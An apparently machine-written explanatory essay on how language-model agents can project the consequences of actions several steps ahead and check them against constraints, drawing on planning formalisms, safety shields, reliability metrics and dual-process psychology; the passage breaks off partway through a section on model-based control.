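# System 2 reasoning in language-model agents and how far they can project consequences before acting

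## Background: agents, states, actions and constraints

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Developers have built such agents for software engineering, research, customer service and robot control. Many of their actions have effects that matter only several steps later. An agent that works out those effects in advance and checks them against the rules it has to follow can avoid mistakes it would otherwise discover too late. Researchers often call this ability System 2 reasoning, after the psychological distinction between slow, effortful thinking (System 2) and fast, automatic thinking (System 1).

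The vocabulary for describing how language-model agents project consequences comes from two fields. Machine learning provides the terms for what language models do, and automated planning, a branch of AI that goes back to the early 1970s, provides those for what an action changes and when it is possible.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens it has so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

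P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A language model writes both one-word answers and ten-page plans one token at a time. It cannot go back and change a token, but it can write a correction later. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for everything that follows, which makes a chain of thought possible.

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer or action. In 2022 researchers found two simple ways to get one without changing the model. Wei and colleagues put worked examples with written-out steps into the prompt (the text the model receives), and Kojima and colleagues just added an instruction to think step by step.

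A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. For mathematics and code, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. Reasoning models need more computing power in both training and use.

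The same survey illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then explains why a sugar cube fits. A reasoning model goes through the clues, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. When a model writes token by token and gives its answer first, the rest of the reply can become a defence of that answer. A long chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee a good answer either, since reasoning systems sometimes produce irrelevant or repetitive chains.

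Many current models let the user switch reasoning off or choose how much to allow, so the difference between the two kinds of model is now a matter of settings. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a test of cooking plans, ran GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort for its baseline and at high effort for a later comparison. A result for GPT-5.4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the effort setting.

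### The agent loop

The loop that most language-model agents follow, in which the model observes, reasons, acts and observes again, goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. (They credit an earlier robotics system, Inner Monologue, with first closing the loop between a language model's actions and feedback from the environment. Their own addition was free-form reasoning in between.)

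Suppose a household robot controlled by a language model has to slice a potato. The model first receives an observation, perhaps a camera image or a line of text, showing a potato on the counter and a closed drawer. It writes a thought, for instance that knives are usually in drawers, and then an action, "open drawer". The surrounding software executes the action and returns a new observation, that the drawer is open and contains a knife. The model now has all of this in its input and writes the next thought or action.

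Yao and colleagues write an agent's context at step t as cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the record of all observations o and actions a so far. A policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each next action given that context. They enlarge the set of available actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all pieces of text. A thought is an action from L. It lengthens the context but does not change the environment, so no observation comes back.

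The software around the model is called the scaffold, or sometimes the harness. It controls when to call the model, what text to send it, and what to do with the output. It may also keep its own record of the environment, block an action, or call the model a second time to review a plan.

In the original ReAct examples, the agent uses thoughts to split a goal into parts, keep track of progress, or apply common sense about where an object is likely to be. It may also use a thought to predict what an action will do. The loop works without this prediction because an agent that tries something impossible can see from the next observation that it failed and try something else.

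### States, actions and transitions

A state is the set of facts about the agent's environment at one moment that affect what can happen next. It includes the fact that the robot is holding the potato, but usually not the colour of the kitchen wall.

A state can include facts that are missing from the agent's observation. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, give the example of a robot that has to put a bowl in the sink while the bowl is inside a closed cabinet. The camera image does not show the bowl, but the bowl's position is still part of the state, and a plan that begins by grasping the bowl will fail.

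An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. *AsgardBench* (2026), a test of household planning, includes rules of this kind in plain English. The agent must be holding the knife to slice something (eggs are an exception), it can hold only one item at a time, and it cannot slice an object that it is holding. So a robot with a potato in its hand and a knife on the counter needs three actions:

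| Action | Preconditions | Facts that stop being true | Facts that become true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put potato on board | holding potato | holding potato | potato on board, hand empty |
| Pick up knife | hand empty, knife on counter | hand empty, knife on counter | holding knife |
| Slice potato | holding knife, potato on board | none | potato sliced |

The change from one state to the next that an action causes is a transition. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *ACPBench*, a collection of test questions about planning, give the standard definition. A state s is a set of facts, and an action a consists of three further sets: preconditions pre(a), facts to add add(a), and facts to delete del(a). The action is applicable in s if pre(a) ⊆ s, in other words if every precondition is among the facts that hold. The next state is then

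t = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which means "take the old state, remove what the action deletes, add what it adds". For the first row of the table, s is {holding potato, knife on counter}. Removing "holding potato" and adding the two new facts gives {knife on counter, potato on board, hand empty}. The knife stays on the counter because nothing moved it. That sounds too obvious to mention, but predicting a state correctly includes getting right all the facts that an action leaves alone.

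A goal is also a set of facts g, and a state s satisfies it if g ⊆ s. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state where it is taken, that ends in a state satisfying the goal.

A constraint is a condition that every state or action on the way to the goal must satisfy. An agent can break a constraint and carry on, whereas an action fails if its preconditions aren't met. In the kitchen of Lu and colleagues, walking has no preconditions, so a robot can carry a bare knife out of the kitchen even if its owner has forbidden it. A person or program has to check that rule separately. The hard cases are downstream violations, where an action is harmless in itself but leads to a broken constraint in some later state.

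The horizon is the number of steps ahead that an agent predicts or plans. In the household domain that Azran and colleagues use, the robot cannot open a container while it is holding something. Suppose the knife is in a closed drawer and the robot's hand is empty. Picking up the potato first is legal, so an agent with a one-step horizon will detect no problem. A two-step horizon is enough to predict that the robot will be at the drawer with its hand full, unable to open it.

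An agent needs a world model to predict what its actions will do. A world model is anything that predicts the next state from a state and an action. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, use the term a little more broadly, for the internal or external representation an agent uses to identify its current state, test preconditions and estimate which states could follow. The language model can serve as its own world model if it describes what the kitchen will look like after the potato is on the board. A separate neural network trained to imitate the environment can also serve as the world model, as can ordinary code. The kitchen of Lu and colleagues is a program that covers 77 actions and 262 objects, stores each object's properties, condition and location, and updates this record after every action.

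### PDDL, planners and validators

Planning researchers write preconditions and effects in a formal language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Drew McDermott and colleagues developed it in 1998 so that different programs could compete on the same problems at the International Planning Competition. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, give a short example from Blocksworld, a traditional exercise in which a robot arm stacks blocks. In their example the arm puts the block it is holding down on the table. Carried over to a kitchen robot with food and a cutting board, the action looks like this:

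```
(:action put-on-board
  :parameters (?f - food)
  :precondition (holding ?f)
  :effect (and (on-board ?f)
               (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?f))))
```

The parameter `?f` stands for any item of food. The precondition is that the robot is holding that item. Under the effects, `not` marks a fact that the action deletes, here that the robot is holding the food. The other two effects add the facts that the food is on the board and the hand is empty. With a potato in place of `?f`, this is the first row of the table above. *Learning adaptive planning representations with natural language guidance* (2023) includes a similar action for slicing. The action's preconditions are that the tool is a knife, the agent is holding it, the agent and the food are in the same place, and the food is sliceable. Its only effect is that the food is sliced.

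Small choices in how an action is described can change whether it is legal. Azran and colleagues print their household actions both in PDDL and in the plain English they give to a model. The English version makes reach a precondition for grasping an object, while the PDDL version makes it a condition on the effect. A robot that grasps at something too far away therefore breaks a rule in the English version, but in the PDDL version it makes a legal move that achieves nothing.

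A full PDDL problem has two parts. The domain file lists the types of object, the possible facts and the actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. A classical planner is a program that takes both files and searches for a valid plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) give the example of a truck in Paris carrying a package that should be in London. The planner has to find a sequence of actions that gets the package there. They also explain that planning by language model lacks the guarantees of soundness (returning only valid plans) and completeness (finding a plan whenever there is one).

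Validating a plan is much easier than finding one. A plan validator goes through a finished plan action by action, checking the preconditions, applying the effects and testing at the end whether the goal holds. The usual choice is VAL, which works the same way whether a planner, a person or a language model wrote the plan. Kokel and colleagues distinguish four possible verdicts: the sequence contains something that is not a proper action, contains an action whose preconditions do not hold at that point, runs to the end but misses the goal, or is a valid plan. Validation takes one pass through the sequence, whereas finding a plan can mean searching an enormous number of states, because n facts that may each be true or false allow up to 2ⁿ combinations.

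Basic plan validation checks only the actions' preconditions and the goal. Constraints on the states in between must be specified separately, and PDDL has had a notation for them since version 3.0, the language of the 2006 planning competition.

All of these guarantees apply only to the world as described. If the PDDL file omits that a potato can roll off the board, the planner will not account for it and the validator will not flag the omission. Guan and colleagues argue for symbolic world models because they simulate a plan's outcome with guaranteed correctness, whereas a language model in the same role adds another layer of errors. The argument is sound within that limit. Classical planning also assumes that each action has one certain outcome and that the initial state is known. Other planners relax these assumptions. For the missing bowl, Azran and colleagues look for one plan that works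 in all of the most likely states, so the robot opens the cabinet before it reaches for the bowl.

### Knowing a rule, predicting a state, checking before acting

When an agent issues the action "slice potato" with no knife in its hand, the error message does not show why the agent made the mistake. The agent may not know that slicing requires a knife. It may know the rule but have lost track of the state, so that its plan assumes a knife it put down six actions ago. Or it may know the rule and have been able to work out the state correctly, but have written the action without applying the rule or checking the state. Salman and colleagues describe something like the last two cases when they warn that a language model may propose an action without maintaining a reliable picture of the environment, the preconditions or the effects.

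The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. An agent that lacks a rule can be given it in a sentence in the prompt, as *AsgardBench* does with its knife. An agent that predicts states poorly needs a better world model, either inside the language model or outside it. An agent that has the knowledge and can predict, but does not check, needs an instruction to do so, a scaffold that withholds each action until the check is done, or training.

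The questions that Kokel and colleagues wrote come close to testing these abilities one at a time. In some, the model must decide whether an action is applicable in a given state, for example whether Zoe can trade her guitar for Dave's ice skates when eight people each own one item. In others, it is given a state and an action and must decide whether some fact holds afterwards, or it is given a whole sequence of actions and must decide whether the sequence is a plan. Because every question specifies what to check, a correct answer is evidence that the model can apply the rule or predict the state when asked. We can learn whether it would make the same check unprompted, halfway through a task and about to act, only by observing its behaviour in the loop.

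## What it means to project state forward and check for violations

Forward projection means rolling the state forward several steps from a candidate action and checking each predicted state against the constraints. The agent starts with a current state s, a candidate action a, a world model W, a set of constraints C and a depth k, which is the number of steps to predict. The procedure has five steps:

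1. Predict the state that a leads to: ŝ₁ = W(s, a). The hat marks a prediction.
2. Choose the action a₁ that would come next, and predict the state after it: ŝ₂ = W(ŝ₁, a₁).
3. Repeat until there are k predicted states or the goal holds in one of them.
4. Test every predicted state, and every action along the way, against C.
5. Keep a, change it or drop it, depending on the result.

An agent can fail by predicting the wrong state, by predicting correctly but never checking for violations, or by finding a violation and taking the action anyway.

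### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to convert a database to a new format on a server with a 100 GB disk. The database takes up 50 GB and an old backup takes up 20 GB. The agent must take a new snapshot, which adds 20 GB, then lock the database, then run the conversion, which needs 25 GB more. The lock cannot be undone. Once the database is locked, there must be two restorable copies besides the live database, and nobody may move or delete files.

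| Plan | Disk use after each action (GB) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot, lock, convert | 90, 90, 115 | Disk too small for the conversion |
| Move old backup offsite, snapshot, lock, convert | 50, 70, 70, 95 | Conversion succeeds |
| Delete old backup, snapshot, lock, convert | 50, 70, 70, 95 | Only one copy left at the lock |

In the first plan, the lock passes a one-step check because 90 GB of the disk is in use, which is under the limit, and there are two copies, the old backup and the snapshot. The problem appears one step later, when the conversion would need 115 GB and the agent can no longer free any space, so the database stays locked and unconverted.

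After taking the snapshot, the agent could still have avoided the overflow by moving the old backup offsite, which would have brought disk usage down to 70 GB. Once the agent applies the lock, it can no longer prevent the overflow. An agent that looks two steps ahead before applying the lock will see the overflow in time.

A mistake about the starting state can make the whole projection wrong. An agent that wrongly believes the old backup is already offsite will start from 50 GB and predict 70, 70 and 95 GB for the first plan. Every figure is 20 GB too low, even though the arithmetic is correct. The agent will also count two restorable copies, so it will approve the lock.

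### How far to look, and along which path

Reinforcement learning researchers have built lookahead checks of this kind for game-playing agents. They call such a check a shield, a program that overrides an agent's action when the action would lead somewhere unsafe. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe et al., 2021) uses the game emulator as the world model. Its shield simulates H steps ahead and blocks an action if it has no safe continuation of that length. With n possible actions at each step, there can be nᴴ paths to try. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so five steps can mean almost 1.9 million paths. The shield usually avoids trying them all by following the agent's preferred path first and exploring others only if that path is unsafe.

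A shield that looks five steps ahead was enough to make two trained agents keep all the rules that Giacobbe and Kroening class as shallow, meaning that a violation can still be avoided ten frames or fewer before it would happen. One such rule is not to overheat the gun in the game Assault. A five-step shield does not help the player avoid missing every pin in Bowling, because the ball leaves the player's hand hundreds of frames before the miss.

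With a short lookahead, an agent can also approve a step that leads to a violation later. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a robot that looks two squares ahead. It avoids a nearby vat of acid but cannot detect that a conveyor belt will carry it into another one. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) explains that this failure occurs when there are more steps between the cause and the violation than the lookahead covers. The right depth therefore depends on the task.

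Atari shields check only for a safe continuation, which is not enough in the disk example. After the lock, the agent could do nothing, and the disk would stay at 90 GB indefinitely. This would break no constraint, so such a shield would allow the lock, and the database would never be converted. An agent with a task has to look for a continuation that is safe and still leads to the goal.

All this makes heavy demands on the world model. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, separate one-step predictors from simulators. A simulator has to answer queries of the form

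p̂(τ | z₀, a₁, …, a_H, c)

which is the probability of a future τ = (z₁, …, z_H) given a starting state z₀, a sequence of actions and the constraints c. They set three conditions. The predictions must stay usable over all H steps, a different action must change the predicted future in a sensible direction, and the future must obey the laws of the domain. A model that predicts "enough disk space" whatever the agent does could be perfectly coherent and still fail the second condition.

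The "laws" in the third condition are facts about how the world works, such as the size of the disk, not the agent's instructions. A good simulator must be able to predict that the agent will break its instructions, since otherwise it could not detect violations.

### Other ways of checking an action

Several common checks resemble forward projection but don't project anything. The simplest is a guardrail (software that screens an agent's actions) that Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, call reactive because it judges safety from the current state and action alone. It can stop an agent from clicking on a phishing link, but it will miss delayed harm, as when an agent deletes logs that a later audit needs. It will also approve the lock at 90 GB.

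Writing a plan is not enough either. A model can give a sensible reason for each step of "snapshot, lock, convert", but the plan contains no disk figures, so the agent could reread it several times without finding a conflict with the 100 GB limit.

A model can also criticise its plan after writing it. Lu and colleagues tried Self-Refine, in which the model drafts a plan and then corrects it in a second pass using a checklist. The second pass includes forward projection if the model works out the disk use after every step, but not if it only looks for missing steps. Checking this late does no harm if the agent hasn't started carrying out the plan, but a review that comes after the agent has locked the database is too late to prevent the lock.

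### Direct and iterative forecasts

A model can also try to predict the later risk directly, without projecting the steps before it. Statisticians have long distinguished two ways of forecasting several steps ahead. In the iterative or recursive strategy, one model predicts the next value, then uses that forecast as input to predict the one after it. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) calls this strategy the oldest and most intuitive. In the direct strategy, a separate model for each horizon predicts the value at that horizon without computing the ones in between.

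Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, give a small example. Let the one-step forecast be

ŷₜ₊₁ = b₁yₜ + b₂yₜ₋₁

Applying it twice gives

ŷₜ₊₂ = b₁ŷₜ₊₁ + b₂yₜ = (b₁² + b₂)yₜ + b₁b₂yₜ₋₁

A direct model would instead fit two new coefficients for yₜ₊₂. In the iterative model, an error e in the first forecast adds b₁e to the second, so errors grow if |b₁| > 1 and shrink if |b₁| < 1.

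Iterating can be more accurate than forecasting directly, despite this accumulation of errors, which is the usual objection to it. When Green and colleagues trained small neural networks to forecast two steps ahead on a widely used dataset, the iterative networks had lower error than the direct ones, though their results varied more between training runs.

The same choice exists for language models. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a direct mode, in which the model judges the risk at a given step straight away, with an iterative mode, in which it first predicts what happens in between. Chen and colleagues chose to judge long-term risks directly because, they argue, predicted states drift from the real ones over several steps, and the environment or an attacker may change things at any stage. Their world model describes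 the next screen, then estimates whether the action will stall the task, create an obstacle or lead away from the goal.

That is a fair reason to prefer direct forecasts in some settings, but a direct forecast is not forward projection. A forecast such as "Locking now will cause trouble later" may be true, but nobody can check how the model reached it. With forward projection, a reader can check each value in the sequence 90, 90, 115 and see that the agent is 15 GB short. The agent needs that figure to repair the plan.

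### Immediate, latent and irreversible failures

A failure is immediate if the environment rejects the action because its preconditions do not hold. If the conversion tool only accepts locked databases, running it too early produces an error message, and the agent can try something else. A latent failure does not block any action when it occurs and shows up only later, sometimes not until the end of the task. A latent failure is irreversible if no later action can repair it. These categories come from Lu and colleagues, whose kitchen benchmark SIMMER counts each kind.

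Leaving the old backup on the disk is a latent failure. The agent can still undo this before locking the database, but not afterwards. The lock is just as permanent in the successful plan, where it does no damage. An agent that refused every irreversible action could never finish this task, so an agent has to work out which irreversible actions lead to a dead end.

An agent can handle immediate failures by trial and error, and it can repair a reversible latent failure once it or somebody else notices. It only has to foresee irreversible failures, so the case for forward projection is strongest where an agent can take actions it cannot undo.

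### Uncertain outcomes, unstated rules and the agent's own choices

The disk example is easy because every action has one known result. Suppose instead that one conversion in ten needs 32 GB. In those cases the good plan ends at 102 GB, and a single rollout using the normal figure of 25 GB won't show it. The agent has to consider several possible futures, and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Small risks also add up. If each of twenty actions has an independent 1% chance of causing a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

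The agent may also be uncertain about the present. For example, another program could be writing to the same disk without the agent detecting it. Chu and colleagues' formal framework allows for this: the agent keeps a belief about the hidden state, and transitions between states are probabilistic.

Unstated constraints are a different problem, because better prediction doesn't solve them. The third plan in the table, which deletes the old backup, has the same disk figures as the successful plan. An agent that had never been told about the two-copy rule could predict every state perfectly and see nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues likewise argue that predicting a state is not the same as predicting a risk.

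Zhao and colleagues tested how much the rules matter by giving their predictors the full rules for the task, rules extracted from other tasks, or (in household tasks only) general safety advice. General advice might be to check that objects are stable, whereas a full rule specifies the object and where it has to go. They scored all the predictions against the full rules.

A rule may also be written down without any software to enforce it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, includes both enforced and unenforced rules. If the airline agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the system returns an error. But the agent also enters how many bags the customer must pay for, and nothing stops it from entering a number that breaks the baggage policy.

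The third difficulty is that a violation may depend on what the agent does next. After the snapshot at 90 GB, a safe path still exists, because the agent can move the backup before locking the database. But if this agent is going to lock the database next, the snapshot leads to a dead end. Whether the snapshot was a mistake therefore depends on whether step 2 of the procedure looks for the best continuation or predicts the likely one.

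*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) defines a minimally interfering shield as one that blocks an action only if the action would make it impossible to guarantee the required outcome. Such a shield would allow the snapshot but block the lock. I think this standard is right only when the shield will still be in place at the next step.

Approving the snapshot achieves very little if nobody checks the lock. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they tested each candidate action in a separate copy of the environment before allowing it. The check on each action was sound, but the agents still committed violations later in the task.

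An agent that reads a warning may change course and avoid the predicted violation, which can make a useful warning look like a false alarm. One way to avoid this problem is to score forecasts against recordings of finished runs, in which the agent's later actions are already fixed.

### What "reliably" requires

Suppose an agent considers 1,000 actions, of which 50 lead to violations. A checker flags 10 of those 50 and nothing else. Its accuracy is 96%, because it is right about those 10 and the 950 harmless actions, but it misses 40 of the 50 violations.

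| Checker | Violations caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0% | undefined |
| Flags 10 real violations | 10 | 0 | 96% | 20% | 100% |
| Flags freely | 45 | 95 | 90% | 90% | 32% |

Recall is the share of real violations that the checker catches, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. The checker with the lowest accuracy in the table is the only one that catches most of the violations. Zhao and colleagues also found that fairly high accuracy often came with low recall.

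Recall has to be measured separately at each depth, since a checker that predicts the next step well may predict the fifth poorly. The definition of a correct prediction also matters. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent inspects an internal report, drafts a summary, publishes a version containing personal data, and confirms that the job is done. Only the third action counts as risky. A checker that predicts a violation at step four would be wrong if scored on the exact step, but right if scored on whether a violation occurs within four steps.

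False alarms are also a problem, because they interrupt the agent unnecessarily. The third checker in the table flags 10% of harmless actions. If its errors are independent, it would interrupt the agent at least once in about 88% of tasks with twenty harmless actions. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm an interruption does compared with a missed violation.

A warning can also be right for the wrong reason. If a checker flagged the lock because it incorrectly counted only one copy of the data, the agent might respond by making another 20 GB copy and push the disk to 110 GB. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measure whether the predicted and actual violations share at least one broken rule.

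Then there is consistency over repeated runs. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may avoid the dead end on Monday and lock the database on Tuesday. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this in τ-bench called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent makes n attempts at each task and c of them succeed, the estimates are

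pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With six successes in eight attempts at a single task, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%, while pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. For irreversible failures pass^k is the relevant figure, because a second attempt cannot unlock the database.

In the original 2024 experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts, was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the agent must have succeeded reliably on some tasks and inconsistently or never on others. Newer models can still score very low. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests multi-stage analytical work and requires every decision to be correct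 in all three attempts. On one group of its tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the other two scored at most 0.111.

An agent can have a low pass^k because it is erratic or because it fails every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails.

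Both measures also depend on what counts as success. τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the customer received the necessary information. An agent that issued a refund without asking for the required confirmation would still pass. A test of whether agents follow constraints has to check the intermediate steps as well.

Severity should also be reported separately. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with violations by their average severity and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that causes minor harm, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of tasks. Few people would consider the two equally safe. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging can hide rare disasters.

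Finally, a forecast has to improve the agent's actions. An agent that learns of the coming overflow might delete the old backup, which breaks a different rule. Counting changed actions would record this as a success. A better test measures how often the agent replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and whether it still finishes the job. The test should also run the same agent with no forecast and with irrelevant text in its place, because any interruption may make an agent more careful.

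## Dual-process theory and what it says about language models

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people think in two ways, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. Daniel Kahneman popularized the idea in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He described System 1 as automatic and nearly effortless, as when someone finishes the phrase "bread and ...", and System 2 as requiring attention, as when someone multiplies 17 by 24. Kahneman used the two systems as convenient fictions for describing the mind and did not claim that they were separate parts of the brain.

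A well-known puzzle brings the two kinds of thinking into conflict. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents. But if it did, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20, not $1.10. The right answer is 5 cents. This check resembles forward projection on a very small scale, since it starts from a supposition, works out what follows and compares the result with a condition. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-3, an early large language model, frequently gave the same wrong answer of 10 cents.

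### What makes thinking Type 2

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, give a more exact version of the theory. Stanovich had introduced "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 as neutral labels for the processes in a dozen or so competing theories. Both psychologists later dropped the labels, which suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems, and now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes. They also separate the features that define each type from those that merely tend to accompany it:

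| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Autonomous; does not need working memory | Needs working memory; involves cognitive decoupling and mental simulation |
| Typical features | Fast, parallel, nonconscious, associative, biased | Slow, serial, conscious, rule-based, correct |

Working memory is the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for the task at hand, such as the result of 17 × 20 (340) while they work out 17 × 24. An autonomous process starts whenever its trigger appears and runs without supervision. Examples include recognising a face and applying a rule practised until it needs no thought. Cognitive decoupling means keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs, so that imagining something does not turn into believing it.

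Speed and accuracy appear only in the bottom row. People can reason through a problem quickly and casually and still be doing Type 2 thinking, and Evans considers it a fallacy to infer from a fast answer that a Type 1 process produced it. He also considers it a fallacy to believe that Type 1 causes all errors and Type 2 is always right. An experienced person's intuition is often correct, and deliberate reasoning can go wrong.

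The best evidence for two kinds of process comes from testing people under pressure. In experiments that Evans, Barston and Pollard published in 1983, participants judged whether conclusions followed from premises. They accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions (for instance, that some addictive things are not cigarettes) but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones (that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional). In later studies, psychologists gave participants less time or had them hold something else in memory. Participants then relied more on whether they believed the conclusion and less on whether it followed. If the pressure had only made the task harder, one would expect more guessing instead. Working memory load seems to disable one way of answering and leave the other intact.

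### Why decoupling matters more than slowness

In the notation for forward projection, the hat on a predicted state ŝ marks it as decoupled from the actual state. An agent that has used 90 GB of a 100 GB disk and is considering a conversion has to reason about a projected 115 GB while remembering that the disk still holds 90. Stanovich, in *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing*, emphasizes sustaining this separation, which a rollout of several steps also requires because every further step builds on a state that does not exist yet.

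A language-model agent can confuse a supposed state with the real one because its plans and observations end up in the same text. For example, the database agent might write "move the old backup offsite, which brings disk use down to 70 GB", get interrupted by an error message and return to the task twenty steps later. If it then treats the 70 GB as an observation, it could reason slowly and at length from that figure and still fill the disk.

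Slowness is neither necessary nor sufficient for forward projection. The Atari shields described earlier look ahead using ordinary code, with nothing resembling effort, and a person can spend an hour on a hard syllogism without predicting any future event. The closest match in dual-process theory is what Evans and Stanovich call consequential decision making, in which people choose by reasoning about or simulating the future consequences of their actions. They list it among the abilities that Type 2 thinking makes possible. Forward projection is a stricter form of it that represents states explicitly and tests each one against the constraints.

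Forward projection requires more than decoupling, though. Being able to imagine the disk after the conversion doesn't help a person who has no idea how much space a conversion takes.

### Being able to override an intuition and noticing the need to

Type 1 processes usually produce an answer first. Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman share a default-interventionist version of the theory, in which that answer stands unless Type 2 reasoning replaces it. Other theorists think the two types run in parallel and compete. Evans and Stanovich reject that view partly because working memory is too limited to use for everything, so most behaviour has to rely on defaults.

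A reasoner needs both the capacity and the disposition to engage System 2. Thompson and colleagues (2018) describe the capacity as being able to inhibit the intuitive answer, build another representation of the problem and carry out the logical or numerical operations. Stanovich assigns capacity and disposition to different levels of the mind. His algorithmic mind is the ability to sustain decoupled representations, an ability that intelligence tests measure fairly well. His reflective mind consists of the goals and habits of thought that determine when that ability is used, including the tendency to think about future consequences before acting.

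Experiments suggest that the two are partly independent. People of higher cognitive ability resist belief bias better than others, but in a 2010 study by Evans and colleagues they did so only when the instructions told them to reason logically. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many thinking biases, including some of the classic framing and anchoring effects, did not correlate with cognitive ability. Some measures, such as tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, do correlate with it, but modestly. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts these correlations at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, so intelligence accounts for about 4% to 12% of the variation in scores.

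Whether people reconsider a first answer depends partly on how right it feels. Thompson and her colleagues found that people spend less time rethinking an intuition when they are confident in it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. People therefore can't rely on a feeling of doubt to alert them to their errors.

In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich adds a third requirement, mindware, meaning the rules and knowledge needed to work out the better answer. His three requirements of detection, override and mindware correspond well to the three explanations for the robot that tries to slice a potato without a knife. The robot may never check (detection), lose track of the state (the capacity behind override) or lack the rule (mindware). When a benchmark question is "is this action applicable?", the model doesn't have to detect the need to check, much as Evans's participants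 didn't have to detect the need for logic once they were instructed to reason logically.

### Model-based and model-free control

Neuroscience has a distinction that comes closer to forward projection than anything in the psychology of reasoning. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain has two ways of valuing an action. In model-free control, an animal stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each experience. A common form of the adjustment is

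Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in state s, r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, α is the learning rate and γ is a discount on later rewards. The animal needs no idea of where an action leads. It only needs to have tried it often enough. In model-based control, the animal works out the value afresh from what it knows about the world:

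Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states, P is a world model that gives the probability of each, and R is the reward for reaching it. To find the value of s′, the animal applies the same formula one step ahead, which amounts to searching a tree of possible futures.

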